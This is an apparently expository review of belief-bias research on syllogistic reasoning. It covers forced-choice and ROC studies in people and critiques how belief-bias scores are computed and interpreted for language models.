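The guessing rate g does not appear in the formula for forced-choice accuracy, so the task could separate the two threshold explanations that fitted the combined 1983 data equally well. If belief changed only guessing, people would choose correctly 78% of the time for both believable and unbelievable conclusions. If belief changed detection, they would choose correctly 66% of the time for believable conclusions and 85% for unbelievable ones.

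### Two ways of showing the arguments

*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Verde and Handley, 2014) introduced this method to research on belief bias. In the first two of its five experiments, people could see both syllogisms at once, and belief had no effect. In the third, they could see only one set of premises at a time, and they chose more accurately when the conclusions were unbelievable. This effect was replicated in the last two experiments, where it depended on people's cognitive ability and thinking style.

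Trippas's thesis describes four forced-choice experiments of these two types. Three of them included both pairs with equally believable conclusions and pairs in which only one conclusion was believable. In "agreeing" pairs the valid argument had the believable conclusion, and in "conflict" pairs the invalid one did. The table gives the proportion of correct choices.

| Thesis experiment | Premises visible | People | Both believable | Both unbelievable | Agreeing | Conflict |
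|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both sets | 20 | .69 | .71 | | |
| 2 | Both sets | 30 | .67 | .69 | .67 | .67 |
| 3 | Both sets | 21 | | | .71 | .68 |
| 4 | One set at a time | 52 | .72 | .77 | .77 | .73 |

Trippas expected people to favour the believable conclusion in the mixed pairs, but they did not. The equally believable pairs may have taught them that belief was no help, so he left those pairs out of Experiment 3. The agreeing and conflict pairs still did not differ significantly.

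His other explanation was that the display changed how people reasoned. In the example above, the two sets of premises differ only in the order of "saws" and "tools", so someone who sees both can compare them directly and hardly needs to think about the conclusion. In Experiment 4, people first saw only the two conclusions. They had to click on an argument to see its premises, which hid the premises of the other.

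With this display, accuracy was .05 higher for unbelievable conclusions (p = .048). This result alone is weak evidence that the display matters, because the difference in Experiment 1 was .02 with a standard error of roughly .03, which is compatible with a true difference of .05. The later replications in the 2014 article make the effect with hidden premises more credible, but a proper test of the display would randomly assign people to one version or the other.

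The effect is still a problem for the claim that belief bias is only a response bias, because neither a lower criterion nor an equal rise in strength could produce it. Trippas also counts it against misinterpreted necessity, since a person who falls back on belief would have no basis for choosing between the two conclusions. The response times give less support to theories in which people search longer when they disbelieve a conclusion. In Experiment 4, people took about 21 seconds per pair for unbelievable conclusions and 22 for believable ones, not a significant difference. In Experiment 1, they were significantly faster when the conclusions were unbelievable.

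### What the mixed pairs add

Trippas sees the similar accuracy on agreeing and conflict pairs as a problem for the response bias account, which he takes to predict that people will pick the believable conclusion. However, if belief only moves the criterion, it should not affect the choices of people who simply compare the strengths of two arguments.

The result is harder to explain if belief makes arguments seem stronger. On that account, a believable conclusion would have had to add about .6 standard deviations of strength across the 22 studies that Trippas and colleagues re-analysed. In a mixed pair only one argument gains this strength, so it does not cancel out. For people as accurate as those in Experiment 4, signal detection theory then predicts about 86% correct for agreeing pairs and 60% for conflict pairs, but the observed figures were 77% and 73%.

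This is some of the better evidence that belief moves the criterion, but it is not decisive. People who see two conclusions that differ in believability may notice the contrast and deliberately discount their beliefs. They might also judge each argument against its own criterion and choose the one that exceeds it by more. A criterion shift would then also favour the believable argument, and neither explanation would fit the result.

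### Harder syllogisms and less time

Trippas and colleagues also used confidence ratings to look for conditions in which belief affects accuracy. In Experiment 1 of *The SDT model of belief bias*, some people judged simple syllogisms, such as "all bananas are queels; no queels are reptiles; so no bananas are reptiles". The premises of these syllogisms fit only one mental model. Others judged the complex syllogisms common in this research, whose premises fit several.

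Selective scrutiny implies that belief should affect accuracy for both simple and complex syllogisms. Mental model theory and selective processing theory imply an effect for complex syllogisms only. The results agreed with these two theories, though people who judged the simple syllogisms got nearly all of them right, which left little room for belief to affect accuracy.

The thesis reports this experiment and two more with complex syllogisms. In one, some people had only ten seconds per problem, and in the other, some read instructions to follow their gut feeling. The table shows the average area under the ROC, where .5 is chance.

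| Syllogisms and conditions | People | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, standard instructions, no time limit | 47 | .89 | .90 |
| Complex, standard instructions, no time limit (first sample) | 44 | .64 | .70 |
| Complex, same conditions (second sample) | 44 | .66 | .59 |
| Complex, same conditions (third sample) | 32 | .68 | .65 |
| Complex, ten-second limit | 42 | .61 | .60 |
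| Complex, "gut feeling" instructions | 34 | .64 | .61 |

Belief had a significant effect on accuracy only in the first sample with complex syllogisms. Two other samples judged the same kind of syllogism under the same conditions, and their average accuracy differed in the opposite direction. Experiments of this size may be too noisy to measure a small effect, or the samples may have contained different kinds of reasoners. The ten-second limit made people answer faster without significantly reducing their accuracy.

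In Experiment 2 of *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas and colleagues also measured cognitive ability. Thirty-six people had a ten-second limit and 49 had none. As the response bias account predicts, believable conclusions made people with lower ability more willing to say "valid" but did not change their accuracy. People with higher ability tended to discriminate better when the conclusions were unbelievable.

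### Ability or willingness to think

People may reason well because they have the ability or because they make the effort. Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *Better but still biased*, tried to separate the two. They gave 191 University of Waterloo students 64 complex syllogisms, with confidence ratings, and two sets of short tests. One set measured cognitive ability with tests of vocabulary, numeracy and simple probability judgements. The other measured analytic thinking style with problems that have a tempting wrong answer, including the three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of these questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

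Ability and style each predicted how well students told valid from invalid arguments, even with the other in the regression. Only style clearly predicted the extra accuracy for unbelievable conclusions (the SDT interaction index from the font study). Alone, style explained 6% of the variation between students on this index, and ability explained 2%. With both in the regression, style remained significant (p = .005) and ability did not (p = .91). More analytic students also had a smaller belief-driven response bias.

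The researchers concluded that some people reason better about unbelievable conclusions because they think more, not because their thinking is of higher quality. This is plausible, but the tests cannot fully separate thinking style from ability. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody can solve the bat-and-ball problem without some ability. In a regression, whichever of two related traits is measured more precisely also tends to look like the stronger predictor, and the style score was based on 27 problems, compared with 19 for ability.

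The raw endorsement rates also fit awkwardly with theories about counterexamples. When the researchers split the students at the median on thinking style, the more analytic half accepted 75% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and the other half accepted 53%. A search for counterexamples should mainly help people reject invalid arguments, but the two halves accepted invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions at similar rates, 31% and 35% respectively. The analytic students may have been less inclined to dismiss a conclusion just because it was false.

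### How opposite effects can average to nothing

In 2018, Trippas and colleagues returned to the Waterloo data to explain why they had found almost no average effect of belief on discriminability across the 22 studies. They suggested that opposite effects in two groups might cancel out. For example, half the participants might search for counterexamples to unbelievable conclusions and have a d′ of 1.2 for those and .8 for believable ones. The other half might find unbelievable content confusing, as transitive-chain theory predicts, and have a d′ of .4 for unbelievable conclusions and .8 for believable ones. The average would then be .8 for both kinds of conclusion, even though belief affected everyone's reasoning.

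The researchers grouped the 182 students who had scores on the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test. They classed the 111 who answered at least one question correctly as analytic and the 71 who got all three wrong as intuitive. The hierarchical probit regression described earlier included this grouping and its interactions with validity and believability. The table gives d′ for each group, with 95% credible intervals.

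| Group | People | Believable | Unbelievable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 111 | .91 [.81, 1.02] | 1.38 [1.20, 1.56] | .47 |
| Intuitive | 71 | .55 [.44, .66] | .49 [.29, .69] | −.06 |

The effect of believability on d′ differed credibly between the groups, and the interaction term implies that it was about .56 larger in the analytic group, with an interval from .24 to .80. The intuitive group's effect was close to zero, so these students lowered the average effect, but the data do not show that they reasoned worse about unbelievable conclusions. Weighted by group size, the average effect is .26, just inside the upper end of the interval of −.17 to .27 calculated earlier for the 22 studies. If each group's effect were the same in every study, the average of .05 observed across those studies would require only about a fifth of participants to be analytic, compared with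 61% here.

### How much the split can prove

If belief bias were only a response bias, the analytic students should not have had a higher d′ for unbelievable conclusions. Unequal spreads are unlikely to explain this difference. In the 2015 analysis, the more analytic half of the students had criteria for the two kinds of conclusion that were about .57 apart, measured from the mean of the invalid arguments. Even with a spread ratio of 1.23, the highest value in the meta-analysis's interval, that gap would produce a false difference in d′ of only about .11.

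The analytic students were also further from chance. People who barely reason about syllogisms cannot reason much better about some than others, so an effect found only in good reasoners may partly reflect how much room each group had to show it. This is probably not the whole explanation. The analytic students' d′ was about 50% higher for unbelievable conclusions than for believable ones. The same proportional increase would have raised the intuitive students' d′ from .55 to about .83, well above the upper limit of .69.

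Effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. The syllogisms came last in a session of about 45 minutes, and students who had rushed through the reflection questions may have rushed through the syllogisms too. The groups would then differ in how hard they tried, whatever their usual thinking style.

Researchers who split a sample after seeing an average result can often find some division that produces a difference. This split is more credible than most because earlier work on cognitive ability gave the researchers reason to expect a difference, and the 2015 analysis found a similar pattern without dividing the students into two groups. But both analyses used the same students, so they count as one finding. The independent support comes from the 2013 experiment on ability and the last two forced-choice experiments. All of this work used largely the same materials, and Trippas, Handley and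 Verde took part in all of it. A stronger test would fix the reflection score and the cut-off in advance and use new syllogism forms.

### Arguments people care about

Syllogisms about saws and parrots test beliefs that few people care much about. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, instead used one-sentence arguments about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children and whether television violence causes real violence. Sound arguments gave a relevant reason, such as that spanking works because good studies show that it reduces aggression. Unsound arguments gave an irrelevant reason, such as that television violence causes real violence because children often comment on violent shows while watching them. Students had stated their own views some time earlier and then judged only whether the reason supported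 the claim.

In all three experiments, with 40, 118 and 173 students, participants were more willing to accept arguments for claims they believed, but they were no better or worse at telling sound arguments for those claims from unsound ones, as measured by d′. Students with neutral views were no more accurate than those with strong ones. In the third experiment, students who did better on reasoning questions from a law school admission test discriminated better but were just as biased by their beliefs. This fits the Waterloo finding that ability no longer predicted response bias once thinking style was in the regression.

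There may be a modest effect on d′ despite the null result. Each student judged only five sound and five unsound arguments per topic and side, so individual d′ scores were very noisy. Even in the largest experiment, a difference of less than about .2 could easily have gone undetected. Wolfe and Kurby also cite a study by Thompson and Evans in which the size of people's belief bias on syllogisms did not predict its size on everyday arguments, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

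In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people to rate how much they believed claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and how strong various arguments for each claim were. Good arguments explained their conclusions, while bad ones offered no explanation and contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority. People rated good arguments higher than bad ones and also gave higher ratings to arguments they agreed with.

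Whether belief appeared to change discrimination depended on the analysis. A linear model of the ratings showed no interaction between belief and argument quality. When the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories and used signal detection theory, people discriminated better the more strongly they believed the claim, the opposite of the usual finding for syllogisms. The researchers think the difference may come from the non-linear scale of the signal detection model, because equal gaps in percentage points can correspond to very different values of d′. Whether belief helps people judge political arguments therefore depends on which scale is right, and confidence ratings or a forced choice between two arguments for the same claim could help decide that.

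## Belief bias scores for language models

Language models pick up many common beliefs from the text they are trained on. Researchers have tested whether these beliefs affect how the models judge arguments.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave the same new syllogisms to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5. People and models both said "valid" more often when the conclusion was believable, whether or not the argument was valid. The researchers defined a content effect as the gain in accuracy when belief supports the right answer. For syllogisms, this is accuracy on congruent problems minus accuracy on incongruent ones, which equals the belief index when all four kinds of argument count equally. Most later studies of models use some version of this measure.

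In people and three of the models, the content effect depended significantly on whether the conclusion was believable. Lampinen and colleagues interpreted this as greater sensitivity to logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. But the content effect is H + F − 1 for believable conclusions and 1 − H − F for unbelievable ones. The first is larger whenever the four endorsement rates average more than 50%, so a general tendency to answer "valid" is enough to produce the result.

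### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, wrote 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. They gave all 160 to 14 models, using four prompt styles and three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The models had to answer "correct" or "incorrect".

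Average accuracy was 81.7%, and six models scored above 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6% right, while Llama 3.2 1B was close to chance at 51.9%. Twelve of the 14 models did better on congruent problems, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points (p = .028). More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps, so the researchers concluded that better reasoning reduces reliance on belief.

They knew the objections to difference scores but thought these did not apply, because the models gave yes/no answers without confidence ratings and percentages correct are easy to compare. But yes/no answers do not avoid the problem, because the accuracy gap is calculated from the same endorsement rates as the older indices.

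### Why a gap of 47 points may mean little

Llama 3.2 3B got 82.0% of congruent problems right and 35.2% of incongruent ones, a gap of 46.9 points. DeepSeek V3.1 seems far less biased, with scores of 99.7% and 91.8% and a gap of 7.9 points.

A reader with only these four numbers could try a signal detection analysis by assuming equal spreads, the same d′ for believable and unbelievable conclusions, and criteria equally far on either side of the neutral point. If belief moves the criterion by δ in each direction, then:

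- congruent accuracy = Φ(d′/2 + δ)
- incongruent accuracy = Φ(d′/2 − δ)

For Llama this gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a δ of 0.65, and for DeepSeek a d′ of 4.1 and a δ of 0.68. On these assumptions, belief moved the criterion about as far in both models, and the gap is smaller for DeepSeek because it discriminates better.

The other published results contradict the last assumption for Llama. With symmetric criteria it would have accepted about 46% of the valid arguments, but it accepted only 16%. It also accepted about 2% of the invalid ones. Llama answered "incorrect" to nearly everything, and the choice of problems turned that habit into a large belief bias score. These are the numbers of problems of each kind that the published totals imply:

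| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Most congruent problems are invalid and most incongruent ones are valid, because Poddar and colleagues counted the 80 nonsense problems as unbelievable. A model that always answered "incorrect" would get 78% of the congruent problems right and 26% of the incongruent ones, a gap of 52 points, even though belief played no part in its answers. Without the nonsense problems, the four combinations of validity and believability would contain 18, 20, 20 and 22 problems, and the gap would be 5 points.

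The published accuracy figures also limit the range of each model's four endorsement rates. We can use these ranges to work out what the gap would have been if each kind of argument had counted equally.

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Published gap | Gap with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "incorrect" (hypothetical) | 0% | 0% | +52 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | +46.9 | +5 to +6 |
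| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | +31.6 | +10 to +13 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | under 1% | +28.0 | −3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92% | under 1% | +7.9 | +5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −13.7 | +13 to +15 |

Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek have almost the same gap once the weights are equal. Gemma, which seemed biased against believable conclusions, is among the most biased in their favour. Its published score was negative because it accepted too many arguments of every kind. Across all 14 models, the average gap falls from 10.8 points to roughly 5. Belief still has an effect, but much of the apparent difference between strong and weak models came from the weak ones favouring one answer.

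Equal gaps in percentage points can correspond to different shifts in the criterion, and the published averages are not enough to determine whether d′ differs between believable and unbelievable conclusions. DeepSeek wrongly accepted an invalid argument only about three times in 1,008 answers, so its two values of d′ depend on whether the conclusions in those cases were believable. The 18 valid arguments with believable conclusions are nine syllogisms, each with its premises in two orders, so repeating them under 12 conditions adds little independent evidence.

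### What the four rates show

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) reports accuracy for all four kinds of argument. The researchers tested ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The syllogisms covered all 64 possible pairs of premises and used related terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Each model answered either directly or after reasoning step by step.

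The percentages imply 75 valid and 120 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 87 valid and 102 invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions. These counts make it possible to calculate d′ and c for each kind of conclusion, here with the log-linear correction. The last column shows how much lower the criterion c was for believable conclusions.

| Model | Answer | d′, believable | d′, unbelievable | Difference in c |
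|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct | 3.34 | .90 | 1.81 |
| | Step by step | 3.16 | 2.53 | .81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Direct | 2.93 | 2.25 | 1.86 |
| | Step by step | 3.16 | 4.03 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | Direct | 3.15 | 2.10 | 1.04 |
| | Step by step | 3.96 | 4.49 | .42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Direct | 2.95 | 2.19 | 1.02 |
| | Step by step | 4.00 | 3.94 | .33 |

When answering directly, all ten models had a lower criterion and a higher d′ for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones. The difference in d′ is the reverse of the usual finding in people. Qwen2.5-7B accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion but only 29% of valid arguments with an unbelievable one. Four models accepted all 75 valid arguments with believable conclusions, so their d′ depends on the correction for perfect hit rates, but the other six show the same pattern. Unequal spreads could explain the difference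 in d′ only if the strengths of invalid arguments varied 1.4 to 5 times as much as those of valid ones, depending on the model.

The materials may explain part of the reversal. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, such as "all canines are cats". A model that penalizes arguments for false premises will reject many of these valid arguments. Experiments on people often avoid this problem by linking the conclusion's terms through a nonsense word. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse validity with truth because most valid arguments in their training text have true premises.

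In *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2024) called a problem incongruent if any premise or the conclusion conflicted with common sense. On a multiple-choice test in English, GPT-3.5 got 72.5% of congruent problems and 25% of incongruent ones right, while GPT-4 got 90% and 80%. Under this definition, a valid argument with a false premise is incongruent even if its conclusion is believable, so the gap between congruent and incongruent accuracy is not the belief index.

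Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of belief on the criterion in all four models in the table but did not remove it. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common failure in which a model writes plausible-looking steps that justify the believable answer.

Readers can do these calculations themselves if a study publishes all four endorsement rates and the number of problems behind each, with nonsense problems kept separate, but not if it publishes only an accuracy gap.

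### Looking inside the models

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for belief bias in models' internal activity. They took the average activity just before a model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid". They did the same for judging statements true or false. Each difference is a direction in the model's activity. In their two main models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about .5 to .6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Directions for two unrelated judgements were much less similar to the validity direction. Shifting the activity along the true-false direction also changed the models' answers about validity.

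The models were therefore using overlapping signals for truth and validity. This does not fully settle whether belief moves the criterion or adds strength, because a model answering directly picks whichever answer has the higher probability. Its criterion is fixed, so any effect of belief must look like added strength by the final layer.

They then tried to remove the bias by adding a correction to the internal activity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the accuracy gap fell from .348 to .072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. If the correction had left d′ at its average of about 2.6 and put both criteria near neutral, accuracy would have risen to about 90%. The correction probably either reduced discriminability or left the model leaning towards one answer, but the accuracy gap and overall accuracy are not enough to determine which.

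### Scores that penalise chance

In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of competitions for language software, included a contest on judging whether syllogisms are valid regardless of their content. The contest's "total content effect" is the average of two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones. The second difference is large for any model that favors one answer, even if plausibility has no influence on its answers. A model that always answered "invalid" would have a total content effect of 50 out of 100.

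The contest used the size of each difference and ignored its direction, so chance differences could not cancel out. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated what this does to a model with the same true accuracy a on all four kinds of argument and N problems of each kind:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a)/(πN))

With about 48 problems of each kind, as in the English test, an unbiased model that is 98% accurate would show a content effect of about 2.3 on average. The contest's ranking formula would then give it less than half the score of a perfect model. Only four submissions to the English contest had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased model would show.

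At such high accuracy, mistakes in the test itself also matter. Kartáč and colleagues entered a system that used a small language model to translate each syllogism into logical notation and a theorem prover to check it. It made 21 errors on 500 practice problems, ten of which came from wrong labels in the data.

### An ROC from answer probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can get a graded measure of argument strength without asking for confidence ratings. The procedure is as follows:

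1. Ask for a one-word answer, and record the probabilities of "valid" and "invalid".
2. Take the logarithm of their ratio. These log-odds are above 0 when the model favours "valid".
3. Move a cut-off from the highest log-odds to the lowest, and calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each step, separately for believable and unbelievable conclusions.

Here is an invented example in which believable conclusions add 1.5 to the log-odds of every argument.

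| Conclusion | Log-odds, valid | Log-odds, invalid | H at 0 | F at 0 | Area under the ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelievable | 2, 1, −1 | −0.5, −2, −3 | .67 | 0 | .89 |
| Believable | 3.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 1, −0.5, −1.5 | 1 | .33 | .89 |

The model gets every congruent problem right and two-thirds of the incongruent ones, a gap of 33 points. The areas are equal because the extra 1.5 did not change the order of the arguments within either row. If belief also changed discriminability, the areas would differ.

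No one appears to have published an ROC for syllogisms based on a language model's answer probabilities, but researchers have used this method for other tasks. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked three small models trivia questions and used the probability of each model's own answer as the strength of evidence that the answer was right. This evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions, and most conditions had ROC slopes between .52 and .84. If syllogisms gave similar slopes, researchers would need d_a instead of d′, which seems adequate for most experiments on people. Cacioli also found that raising the temperature changed both the criterion and the area under the ROC, so varying temperature is not a good way to trace an ROC.

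Telling a model how many arguments to expect to be valid might work better, as in the experiments with people. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, told models different base rates and had them judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Models trained only to predict text shifted their log-odds less than the stated odds implied, and most models trained further as assistants shifted them more. Models do not get tired, so researchers could collect thousands of answers for each base rate, though an expectation might still change how a model processes the argument.

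A low acceptance rate can also reflect a bias against one answer word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, then reversed the question so that "No" meant using it. In four of 16 models, most of the apparent reluctance to act came from a preference for the word "No". Asking both whether an argument is valid and whether it is invalid would provide the same check on belief bias tests.

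The probabilities are harder to use when a model reasons step by step, because the written reasoning has usually settled the answer beforehand and the log-odds are probably extreme. Researchers could instead run the model many times on each problem and use the share of "valid" answers as that problem's strength. Poddar and colleagues collected up to ten answers per problem at the higher temperatures and recorded the share that agreed with the majority, but their accuracy and bias scores use only the majority answer.

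Several studies in 2026 calculated d′ and c for newer models on other tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should. GPT-5.5 discriminated better than GPT-5.4 (d′ of 1.78 against 1.37) but was also more inclined to act. The d′ of DeepSeek models barely changed between two generations (1.27 and 1.32), but the criterion moved towards acting.

These measures fail when a model is nearly perfect on one kind of item. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which every model recognised almost all the word pairs it had generated, so they all had nearly the same z(H) after correction. Differences between models in d′ and c came only from false alarms, so neither measure could separate discriminability from bias. The best models of 2025 were already close to this level of accuracy on ordinary syllogisms, so measuring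 belief bias in their successors will require harder arguments.
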